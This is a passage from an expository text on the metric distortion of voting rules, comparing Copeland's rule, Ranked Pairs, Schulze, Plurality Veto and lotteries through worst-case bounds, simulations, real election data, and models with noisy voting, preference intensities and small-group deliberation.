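Copeland's rule has no useful guarantee when there is no Condorcet winner. In the 101-voter election from an earlier section, 100 voters could accept o and reject w, while the remaining voter accepts every candidate. Copeland's rule may still elect w, which only one voter accepts, even though all 101 accept o.

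A better tie-break wouldn't solve this, because a was the sole Copeland winner in the five-candidate election with 1,003 voters, and all but three of those voters could accept e and reject a. Pierczyński and Skowron also construct a case on a plane in which every voter has the same radius.

Ranked Pairs and the Schulze rule avoid such outcomes. Their guarantee depends on the Smith set, the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside it. If the set has ℓ members and ℓ is at least 2, the loss is at most (ℓ − 1)/ℓ:

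1. If o beats the winner w, that victory forms a cycle with the chain of equally large or larger victories that must lead from w to o. All the cycle's members are in the Smith set, so it has at most ℓ contests.
2. No voter can agree with every result in a cycle, because her own ranking has none. On average, then, the victories in the cycle have the support of at most (ℓ − 1)/ℓ of the voters.
3. No victory in the cycle is smaller than o's over w, so at most that share of the voters prefer o to w.

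No deterministic rule can do better for a Smith set of a given size. Suppose the rule elects a on Condorcet's three ballots. The voter who ranks a first could accept everyone, the voter who ranks b first could accept b and c, and the third could accept only c. Then all three accept c but only one accepts a, so the loss is 2/3.

| Rule | Largest possible loss with four candidates |
|---|---|
| Ranked Pairs, Schulze | 3/4, or 1/2 if there is a Condorcet winner |
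| Plurality, Borda | 3/4 |
| Instant-runoff | 7/8 |
| Copeland | Approaches 1, or 1/2 if there is a Condorcet winner |
| k-approval, veto | Approaches 1 |

Copeland's rule ranks below Ranked Pairs here because its two-step guarantee is too weak for this measure. If w beats y and y beats o, up to half of the voters may accept y but not w, and up to half may accept o but not y, which together could be the entire electorate. The same two steps are enough for total distance because they limit how far w can be from o. That limit doesn't help when a candidate just outside a voter's radius counts as a complete failure. The result then depends on how many voters prefer o to w, which Copeland's rule doesn't take into account.

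Long chains of victories can put the Ranked Pairs winner farther and farther from the best candidate, which raises the total distance without limit. But the loss can never exceed 1, and once a voter rejects the winner, moving the winner farther away doesn't add to it. When the Smith set is large, the guarantee of Ranked Pairs is close to 1, so its advantage over Copeland's rule is greatest when cycles are short.

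Pierczyński and Skowron recommended Ranked Pairs and the Schulze rule for both total distance and acceptability. Kempe later proved that the distortion of both rules for total distance grows with the square root of the number of candidates, so the recommendation no longer holds when there are many. It still holds for Ranked Pairs with three or four candidates. The rule then guarantees a distortion of at most 3 for total distance, and an acceptability loss of at most 2/3 with three candidates and 3/4 with four.

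## How large is the loss in typical elections?

With typical ballots, the winner's expected total distance from the voters is usually only 2 to 2.5 times the optimum, even under the worst distances consistent with those ballots. If the distances are typical too, the loss is smaller and can disappear. The guarantee of five for Copeland's rule matters only when there is no Condorcet winner, and fewer than 1% of nearly 2,000 elections to office in three countries lacked one.

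The first figure assumes typical ballots but worst-case distances, while the second assumes that the positions of voters and candidates are also typical.

### The worst distances for a given set of ballots

Frank and Lederer study the first question by computer. For each election, they treat one candidate, o, as the best, fix o's social cost at 1, and use a linear program to find the consistent distances that maximize the winner's social cost. They repeat this with every other candidate as o and keep the highest result.

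The obvious program would include every triangle inequality among the voters and candidates. With 201 voters and 15 candidates, there are about five million. Frank and Lederer need only about 50,000 constraints, because they use just the distances d(i, X) from voters to candidates and the distance t(X) from each candidate X to o. If voter i ranks X above Y, the main constraints are

$$t(X)\le t(Y)+2\,d(i,o)\qquad\text{and}\qquad d(i,X)\le d(i,o)+t(Y)$$

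Both follow from the triangle inequality and the fact that voter i is at least as near to X as to Y. The first limits how close i can be to o, and the second limits how far i can be from X. Frank and Lederer prove that any solution extends to a full metric in which the winner does at least as badly. An election of this size takes about 20 seconds on one processor core.

The 21-voter election from the first section is small enough to solve by hand. The bounds given earlier put the worst case for its Condorcet winner, C, between 2.23 and 2.82. The exact answer is 34/14 ≈ 2.43, with B as the best candidate:

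| Voters | Ranking, best to worst | Distance to B | Distance to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | A, C, B, D | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | B, D, C, A | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | C, B, D, A | 1 | 1 |
| **Social cost** | | **14** | **34** |

Reaching 2.82 would require all ten voters who prefer B to C to be exactly at B. The first three rank A above B, so A would have to be there too. The seven voters in the third row rank C above A, so C would then also have to be there. The full ballots therefore rule out the worst case that the 11–10 result alone would allow.

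### 840,000 simulated elections

Frank and Lederer generated ballots in 14 ways:

| Model | How it produces ballots | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | Each voter gets a random ranking, and all rankings are equally likely | 1 |
| Cube | Voters and candidates have random positions in a cube with 1, 3, 5 or 15 dimensions, and voters rank by distance | 4 |
| Ball | The same, in a ball with 3, 5 or 15 dimensions | 3 |
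| Mallows | Rankings scatter more or less widely around one shared ranking | 3 |
| Urn | Each ranking a voter draws becomes likelier for later voters | 3 |

For each model, the experiments used 5, 10 and 15 candidates and 20 electorate sizes from 11 to 201 voters, with 1,000 elections per combination. They tested five lotteries: random dictatorship, the maximal lottery, its counterpart based on majority results alone, a randomised Plurality Veto, and the mixture that guarantees distortion of at most 2.753.

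The average worst-case ratio was usually between 2 and 2.5. The two kinds of maximal lottery performed almost identically, even though one guarantees a ratio of at most 3 and the other only 4. The mixture did best overall, averaging between 2 and 2.15 in nearly every setting. Its lead over the maximal lotteries was small, which Frank and Lederer regard as an argument for them, since they have other merits, such as Condorcet consistency.

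Random dictatorship was often clearly worse when voters' opinions had some structure, because it can miss a compromise candidate whom most voters rank second. In most of the simulations its ratio was at least 2 in every election, including those where other rules did much better.

Maximal lotteries did relatively badly with five candidates on a line. In that setting, the Condorcet winner often beats a neighbour only narrowly, and the distortion can then be close to 3. In most models, the average distortion of maximal lotteries fell as the number of candidates grew.

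Averages can hide large losses. For every rule, the urn model produced elections with a ratio close to the rule's worst-case guarantee. Large groups of voters cast identical ballots in this model, as they do in most of the worst-case elections described earlier.

Frank and Lederer also used Spotify's daily charts from 2017, with countries as the voters and songs as the candidates. After they removed incomplete rankings, a typical day had 40 to 50 countries and about 20 songs. The results were similar, with random dictatorship often doing much worse than the other rules. In the first three months, one song was often so dominant that every rule except random dictatorship had a very low ratio.

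### What the simulations imply for Copeland's rule

Copeland's rule was not among the five rules. But like both kinds of maximal lottery, it is Condorcet-consistent, so all three have the same ratio whenever there is a Condorcet winner.

Every simulated electorate had an odd number of voters, so the one-dimensional elections all had a Condorcet winner, and maximal lotteries and Copeland's rule give the same results in them. Condorcet winners are also common in higher dimensions. *Map of Elections* (2024), which compares 480 artificial elections, finds one in almost all of its elections from cubes with 3, 5, 10 and 20 dimensions.

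Elections without a Condorcet winner can't change the average ratio much if they are rare. The ratio for Copeland's rule is at most 5, and no ratio is below 1. If 5% of elections had no Condorcet winner, the average ratio for Copeland's rule could exceed that of a maximal lottery by at most 0.05 × (5 − 1) = 0.2.

### Ballots with nothing in common

Impartial culture is different, because it rarely produces a Condorcet winner when there are many candidates. *Map of Elections* has just one such election with a Condorcet winner. For this model, however, Frank and Lederer prove a result that does cover Copeland's rule. Take any deterministic rule whose distortion with m candidates is finite, where m is at least 3. As the number of voters grows, its expected worst-case ratio approaches

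$$2+\frac{1}{m-1}$$

This is 2.5 with three candidates, 2.25 with five and 2.11 with ten.

With enough voters, all possible rankings are about equally common. Suppose they are exactly equally common, w wins, and o is the best candidate. In the worst case, every other candidate is at distance 2 from o. The voters who rank o first are at o, and everyone else is at distance 1 from o, which makes the average distance to o equal to 1 − 1/m. The distances to w are as follows:

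- Half of the voters prefer w to o and are at distance 1 from w.
- A share 1/m of the voters are at o, at distance 2 from w.
- The remaining share, ½ − 1/m, are at distance 3 from w.

The average distance to w is therefore 2 − 1/m, and dividing by 1 − 1/m gives the formula.

The calculation is the same whichever candidate wins. The ballots give no basis for choosing one candidate over another, so a sophisticated rule does no better than a simple one. Plurality voting and the Borda count, which guarantee only 2m − 1, have the same limit as Copeland's rule and Plurality Veto. The condition of finite distortion is needed because a few very bad elections could otherwise dominate the average.

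When all rankings are equally common, only randomization lowers the ratio. A lottery that gives every candidate the same chance has a ratio of 2. Random dictatorship approaches this value, so it is among the best rules here even though it did worst with structured opinions.

Real electorates rarely resemble impartial culture, where each voter's ranking is independent of the others', no candidate is widely liked or disliked, and in a large electorate every pairwise vote is close to a tie. Frank and Lederer call the model somewhat unrealistic and use it because it is mathematically convenient. The theorem is best read as a result about electorates with no shared opinions. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* studies a less extreme case, in which voters rank by distance but make random errors, and finds a bound for Copeland's rule that doesn't depend on the number of candidates.

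### When the distances are typical too

Frank and Lederer's program assumes the worst distances even when the ballots come from known positions. The ball model, in which a very large number of voters are spread evenly through a ball, shows how much difference this can make. For any two candidates, the points equally far from both form a flat boundary. The centre is on the same side as the candidate nearer to it, and so are more than half of the voters. So the candidate nearest the centre is the Condorcet winner.

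That candidate also has the lowest social cost, because the voters' total distance to a candidate rises as the candidate moves away from the centre. Copeland's rule therefore elects the best candidate, and the true ratio is 1. The worst-case ratio for the same ballots is typically around 2.

Real populations are less symmetrical. In *Of the People*, Cheng, Dughmi and Kempe (2017) study how much it matters whether candidates are representative, meaning drawn from the same distribution as the voters. They fix the voters' positions, draw two candidates at random and average the ratio under majority voting, which is equivalent to Copeland's rule when there are two candidates.

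The earlier election with 49 voters at 0 and 51 at 1 shows why the loss might be smaller when candidates are representative. If each candidate is equally likely to be at 0 or at 2, the two candidates differ half of the time, and the expected ratio is ½ × 1 + ½ × 2.92 = 1.96. If the candidates are representative, they can only be at 0 or 1. When they differ, the majority elects the one at 1, who has a social cost of 49 compared with 51 for the other, so the expected ratio falls to 1.

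Drawing both candidates at random from the voters doesn't always remove the loss. Suppose 49 voters are at 0, 30 at 1 and 21 at 2. The majority can choose the worse candidate only if one candidate is at 0 and the other at 2, which happens about 21% of the time. If the 30 indifferent voters side with the candidate at 2, that candidate wins with a total distance from the voters of 128, against 72 for the other. The expected ratio of the winner's total distance to the better candidate's is about 1.16, and no other division of the voters among these three points raises it above 1.18.

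A follow-up, *On the Distortion of Voting with Multiple Representative Candidates* (2017), allows many candidates but studies points systems, not Copeland's rule.

Political scientists have used a different measure to compare more rules. It is 100% for a rule that always elects the candidate with the highest total utility, and 0% for one that does no better than a random winner. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) traces this work from Samuel Merrill's spatial simulations to a recent study by Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit, who simulated 36 voting methods. They found that Condorcet methods and the Borda count did best, with instant-runoff and plurality voting well behind. The percentages don't translate directly into distortion, but they show that Borda can do well on average despite its very poor worst case.

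When voters' utilities come from a distribution that treats all candidates alike, a points system maximises expected total utility among all voting rules. *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) extends this earlier result, for large electorates, to other measures of welfare, including one that considers only the worst-off voter.

The reason is simple if each voter's utilities are also independent of every other voter's. A candidate's place on a ballot then determines that voter's expected utility for the candidate, and adding these expected utilities over all ballots gives a points system. If utilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the expected utilities for successive places are equally spaced, and the system is the Borda count. But independence is a strong assumption. The argument no longer applies when voters and candidates have positions in a shared space, because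 one voter's ballot is then also evidence about the utilities behind other voters' ballots.

### How often there is a Condorcet winner

Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, counted Condorcet winners in four large collections of ranked ballots:

| Elections | Number | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 100% |
| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 99.6% |
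| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.6% |

Only 16 of the 1,936 elections in the first three rows had no Condorcet winner. The American set includes 28 elections for officers of the American Psychological Association. The online polls that had a Condorcet winner averaged nine options and only 33 ballots. Small electorates make ties more likely, and more options create more opportunities for cycles.

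Outside politics, the share of elections with a Condorcet winner varies widely. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (Boehmer and Schaar, 2022) finds one in 86% of its elections, which include sports results, but in only 37% of those that rank cities. Another 8% of the full collection have only a weak Condorcet winner, whose distortion is also at most 3. In those elections, Copeland's rule may elect a different candidate who has more outright wins.

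*Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) offers a partial explanation for such differences. Disagreement about several policy issues tends to produce cycles, and differences in the candidates' quality tend to suppress them.

Copeland's rule would seldom have changed the result of American ranked-choice elections. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) finds that instant-runoff voting almost always elected the Condorcet winner. One exception was Alaska's special congressional election in August 2022. Nick Begich would have beaten either opponent head to head, but he was eliminated first because he had the fewest first-choice votes.

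The cycles that do occur can be much less dangerous than the one in the 101-voter election, where the winner lost to the best candidate by 100 to 1. In a 2021 city council election in Minneapolis, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. Each of the three also beat both remaining candidates, so they tie under Copeland's rule with three wins each.

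About 10,000 people voted. If they had all ranked these three candidates, even Gordon, who suffered the largest defeat, would have had the support of 48.9% of them against Arab. The bound for one contest then implies that any of the three would have had a social cost at most 3.09 times the optimum.

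## What changes when voters reveal strength of preference, or when costs are not distances?

Copeland's rule has no distortion guarantee if we measure voters' gains instead of their distances and assume only that each voter's utilities add up to 1. With distances, information about how strongly voters feel improves the guarantee. It lowers the guarantee from 5 to 3.34 if voters mark their strong preferences, to 2 in one model of noisy voting, and to 2.78 if groups of three voters discuss pairs of candidates.

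### Utilities that add up to 1

The original definition of distortion, from 2006, uses utilities rather than costs, so distortion is the best candidate's total utility divided by the winner's. Most work on this model assumes that each voter's utilities are at least 0 and add up to 1.

Suppose 90 voters choose among ten candidates. Nine of the candidates are each the first choice of ten voters, and every voter ranks the tenth candidate, z, second. Then z beats each rival by 80 to 10 and is the Condorcet winner. But each voter could give her favourite almost all of her utility and z almost none, so that z's total is as close to 0 as we like while each rival's is close to 10. Every Condorcet-consistent rule must elect z, so every such rule has unbounded distortion. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, report unbounded distortion for both Copeland's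 rule and the Borda count.

Like the Condorcet winner nobody ranked first in the earlier election, z depends entirely on second places, which guarantee no utility. With m candidates, a first place guarantees a utility of at least 1/m, because a voter's favourite can't be below her average utility. The plurality winner has at least n/m first places among n voters, so its total utility is at least n/m². No candidate's total can exceed n, so plurality voting has a distortion of at most m².

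Anshelevich and colleagues report in their survey that no deterministic rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The same 90 ballots show why. A rule that avoids z must elect one of the other nine candidates, say w. The ten voters who rank w first could be indifferent among all ten candidates, while the other 80 split their utility equally between their favourite and z. Then w's total utility is 1 and z's is 41. With m candidates, the ratio in such elections grows like m²/2.

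Lotteries have much lower distortion. According to *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022), the lowest distortion they can guarantee is between about √m/2 and 2√m, and it is exactly 3/2 with two candidates. An example with 100 candidates and 100 voters shows where the square root comes from. Suppose ten of the candidates are each the first choice of ten voters. Under any lottery, at least one of these ten, say *a*, wins with probability at most 1/10. If *a*'s supporters give *a* all their utility and everyone else is indifferent, *a*'s total utility is 10.9 and every other candidate's is 0.9. The lottery's expected total is then at most 1.9, so its distortion is at least 10.9/1.9, or about 5.7.

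More structure in the utilities also lowers distortion. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) describes candidates by d features and assumes each voter's utility is a linear function of them. Plurality's distortion then grows like d times the smaller of the number of voters and the number of candidates.

The best rules for distances can be very poor for utilities. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) shows that Plurality Veto's distortion for utilities grows with the number of voters. For example, suppose 50 voters rank a, w, b, another 50 rank b, w, a, and one voter ranks w first. The two large groups veto all of each other's points, so w wins with only one first-place vote. The total utility of w can be as low as 1/3, while that of a is 50⅓, or 151 times as much. A modified rule, Pruned Plurality Veto, first removes candidates with very few first-place votes. Alipour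 and Goyal describe it as optimal up to a constant factor among deterministic rules in both models.

### What the triangle inequality rules out

When costs are distances, the 90 ballots guarantee that z's social cost is at most 1.25 times the optimum. Eight ninths of the voters prefer z to any given rival, so the bound for one contest gives 2/(8/9) − 1 = 1.25.

Suppose instead that costs could be any numbers. The ten voters who rank w first might have a cost of 0 for w and 1,000 for z, while the other 80 have a cost of 1 for both. The total cost would then be 10,080 for z and 80 for w. If costs are distances, the triangle inequality rules this out. If one voter is at w and 1,000 away from z, the two candidates are 1,000 apart. As in the proof for one contest, each of the 80 voters who prefer z must then be at least 500 from w.

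Utilities that add up to 1 also limit each voter's stake. If we define a voter's cost for a candidate as 1 minus her utility, the costs satisfy the triangle inequality with every two candidates at distance 1, because a voter's costs for two candidates differ by at most 1 and add up to at least 1. Copeland's guarantee of 5 therefore applies to these costs. When each voter gives her favourite a utility of 1, z's total cost is 90 and each rival's is 80, a ratio of 1.125. The ratio is unbounded only when we compare total utilities, because z's is close to 0.

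Another way to restore a guarantee for utilities is to assume that voters care about each other. *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (2023) assumes that each voter ranks candidates by a weighted average of her own utility and the electorate's average utility. If every voter gives the electorate's average a weight of at least γ, and at least half of them prefer w to o, then o's total utility is at most 2/γ − 1 times w's. A Copeland winner is linked to any other candidate by at most two such majorities, so the rule's distortion is at most (2/γ − 1)², which is 5 when γ is about 0.62. Voters still submit only rankings, and their utilities need not add up to a fixed total. But they have to know how good each candidate is for everyone else, which the organiser of an election doesn't know.

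### Marking strong preferences

In *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice*, Abramowitz, Anshelevich and Zhu (2019) again treat costs as distances, but have voters provide slightly more than a ranking. For each pair of candidates, a voter reports which one she prefers and whether the preference is strong, meaning that the other candidate is more than τ times as far from her as the one she prefers. The rule gives strong votes extra weight.

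With two candidates, the best possible guarantee for a deterministic rule is

$$\delta=\max\left\{\frac{\tau+2}{\tau},\ \frac{3\tau-1}{\tau+1}\right\}$$

The first term comes from a tie between two groups with strong preferences, one exactly at its candidate and the other just above the threshold, and raising τ makes these groups more alike. The second term comes from a tie between two groups with weak preferences, one nearly indifferent and the other just below the threshold. These groups become less alike as τ rises. The two terms are equal when τ is 1 + √2, or about 2.41, which gives a guarantee of 1.83.

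At that threshold, a strong vote counts as 2.41 weak ones. In the election where 51 nearly indifferent voters outvoted 49 who were at o, the 49 now have a combined weight of 118, and o wins.

With more candidates, Abramowitz and colleagues use these weights to decide every pairwise contest, then elect a member of the uncovered set, for example by applying Copeland's rule to the weighted results. If each victory guarantees a factor of δ, the two-step property guarantees at most δ². The weights also preserve the inequality SC(w) ≤ SC(y) + 2SC(o), so δ + 2 is also a bound. δ² is the smaller bound when δ is below 2.

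| Threshold τ | Two candidates | More than two candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (rankings only) | 3 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 2.33 | 4.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2.41 | 1.83 | 3.34 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 2.64 | 4.64 |

A very high threshold helps little because hardly any preferences pass it, and a threshold near 1 helps little because almost all do.

In 2019, a distortion guarantee of 3.34 was better than any known from rankings alone, but Plurality Veto, which uses only rankings, has since achieved 3. Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities*, get below 3 with a simpler ballot, on which voters rank the candidates and mark large gaps between consecutive ones. With ten candidates, each voter judges nine gaps instead of 45 pairs. The paper's rule matches voters to each other instead of counting pairwise wins.

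Leaving out voters with weak preferences improves the distortion guarantee, even if we know nothing else about preference strength. If only voters with strong preferences vote in each pairwise contest and τ = 2, distortion is at most 2 for two candidates and at most 4 for more. The corresponding bounds are 3 and 5 when everybody votes and all votes count equally.

Knowing the exact ratio of every voter's distances would lower the guarantee to √2 for two candidates and to its square, 2, for more. It can't go below √2 because a ratio doesn't show how far away a voter is. If P is at 0 and Q is at 1, with half of the voters at 0.29 and half at 1.71, each voter is 2.41 times as far from one candidate as from the other, so the two groups look equally passionate. But the second group is beyond Q and has more at stake, so P's social cost is 1.41 times Q's.

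The organiser needs to know only how many voters on each side of a contest have strong preferences and how many have weak ones. Abramowitz and colleagues suggest estimating these numbers from donations, rally attendance or social media activity, and only for the leading candidates. They assume that the reports are truthful, and argue that people are less likely to exaggerate when showing passion takes time or money. But donations also depend on income, and the guarantee requires the threshold between weak and strong preferences to be the same for everyone.

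### When close calls are coin tosses

A voter's strength of preference can also affect the result without anyone asking about it. Voters make mistakes, and they make more of them when two candidates are about equally far away. In the model of *Metric distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, the probability that voter i ranks X above Y depends only on the ratio of her distances. The main example is

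$$\Pr(X\text{ above }Y)=\frac{1}{1+\left(\dfrac{d(i,X)}{d(i,Y)}\right)^{\theta}}$$

A voter twice as far from Y as from X ranks X higher with probability 80% if θ is 2 and 94% if θ is 4. This probability approaches 100% as θ grows.

Noise helps because it splits the indifferent voters who cause the worst outcomes. In the 51–49 election, the 51 voters at the midpoint now each toss a coin, so o can expect 74.5 votes. In the 101-voter election that brought Copeland's distortion close to 5, the bad candidate w won by beating y 51 to 50. With θ = 2, w can expect only 30.5 votes against y.

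For very large electorates, the distortion of Copeland's rule is at most Δ or Δ², whichever is larger, where Δ is the bound for a single contest. With θ = 2, Δ is √2, so the distortion is at most 2. With θ = 4, the bound is about 3.4.

The bound is too loose when there is little noise. As θ grows, Δ approaches 3, so the bound Δ² approaches 9, although the distortion without noise is 5. The bound is already 5.15 when θ is 9. As with the first easy bound of 9, squaring does not account for the same voters deciding both contests. The paper formulates a tighter bound as an optimisation problem over voters' distances to all three candidates, but leaves solving it and recovering the bound of 5 to future work.

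Noise reverses the ranking of some rules by distortion. Plurality Veto and Random Dictatorship have better guarantees than Copeland's rule without noise, but with noise their distortion grows with the number of candidates, because noise changes first places much more easily than pairwise results. Suppose a voter is at distance 0.1 from o and 0.9 from each of 100 rivals, and θ is 2. She ranks o above any given rival with probability 98.8%, but ranks o first with probability only 45%.

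Alipour and Goyal apply the same idea to utilities between 0 and 1. A voter ranks X above Y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βx)), where x is her utility for X minus her utility for Y. Copeland's rule and the Borda count then both have a distortion of at most

$$\beta\,\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

in large electorates. This is 2.16 when β is 1 and 5.07 when β is 5. The bound grows without limit as the noise vanishes, as it must, since Copeland's rule has unbounded distortion without noise. The 90-voter election is harmless here. If voters give their favourites everything, the 80 who used to rank z above w toss a coin between them, and w beats z by about 50 to 40.

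Plurality voting, the best deterministic rule for utilities without noise, is now much worse, with a distortion of at least about 73 when β = 5 and there are at least 150 candidates. Deterministic rules that use only majority results, or margins rounded to a fixed precision, can't do much better than Copeland's rule, since their distortion is at least about 5β/8 when β is large.

Both models need only rankings from voters, but both assume that voters' errors take a particular form. Voters must err independently, so the models don't cover cases where a misleading news story pushes many voters in the same direction. In the model with distances, a voter never misjudges a candidate at her exact location, and a voter 100 units from one candidate and 102 from another is almost guessing between them. The chance of ranking one candidate above another also can't depend on who else is running, which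 the distance paper calls somewhat restrictive.

### Discussing candidates in small groups

Ratios of distances don't show which voter has the larger stake, but voters may learn this by talking to each other. In *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation*, Goel, Goyal and Munagala (2025) draw random groups of k voters and ask each group to choose between two candidates. One candidate beats another if at least half of the groups would choose the first, and Copeland's rule then counts the wins.

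Two models describe how a group chooses between two candidates. In the averaging model, the group chooses the candidate with the smaller total distance to its members. In the random choice model, each member's influence is proportional to the difference between her distances to the two candidates, and the group chooses each candidate with probability equal to the share of total influence held by the members who prefer that candidate.

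| Group size | Averaging model | Random choice model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary voting) | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.41 | 3.35 |
| 3 | 2.78 | 2.31 |
| 4 | no specific figure | 1.91 |

The figures are upper bounds on the distortion of Copeland's rule. Groups of three bring the distortion below 3, the limit for deterministic rules based on individual rankings. In the random choice model, groups of four also bring it below 2.1126, the limit for lotteries. In both models the distortion approaches 1 as the groups grow, and the group size needed for a given guarantee doesn't depend on the number of candidates.

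The 51–49 election shows how even groups of two help. If either member of a pair is at o, the pair chooses o, because voters at the midpoint are indifferent. Candidate w can win only in the 26% of pairs where both members are at the midpoint.

Goel and colleagues derive their bounds by asking how strongly voters can favour o on average if w wins half of the groups. They express each voter's preference for o as a share of the distance between the candidates, from −1 to 1. If the average is θ, w's social cost is at most (1 + θ)/(1 − θ) times o's. With individual voters, θ is at most 1/2, which gives the familiar factor of 3. With groups of three in the averaging model, θ is at most about 1/4, which gives 5/3 for one contest and 25/9, or 2.78, for two.

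For pairs, squaring the bound for a single contest would give 5.83, but analyzing both contests jointly lowers this to 3 + √2, or about 4.41. An example shows that this bound cannot be improved. Let w, o and y be on a line at 0, 1 and 2, with 70.7% of the voters at o and 29.3% at y. Half of all random pairs have both members at o. These pairs are indifferent between w and y and may choose w. The other half include someone at y and may choose y over o. So w can reach o in two steps, through y, although w's average distance from the voters is 1.293, about 4.41 times o's average of 0.293.

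The results depend on asking groups to compare candidates in pairs. Suppose instead that each group names its favourite from the full list, and that every possible group has its own candidate, at distance 1 from its members and 3 from everyone else. Another candidate is just over 1 away from all voters, but no group names it. Any rule that chooses among the groups' favourites has a distortion of at least 3, for any fixed group size. Plurality Veto is such a rule, so in this example discussion doesn't lower its distortion, although it does lower that of Copeland's rule.

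Voters don't have to report any numbers to the organiser, but they must give up time. In the averaging model, the number of groups needed grows with log m if each group ranks all m candidates. In the random choice model, it grows like m log m.

The discussions are highly idealised, because members must convey honestly how much each choice would cost them and the group must compare those costs correctly. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out party loyalty and differences in persuasiveness. They prefer small groups partly because psychological experiments found that people start to conform in groups of about five. They also test a version of the random choice model in which strong preferences carry less weight, with a member's influence growing only with the square root of the strength of her preference. The bound for groups of three then rises from 2.31 to 2.98, and for very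 large groups it approaches 2 instead of 1.
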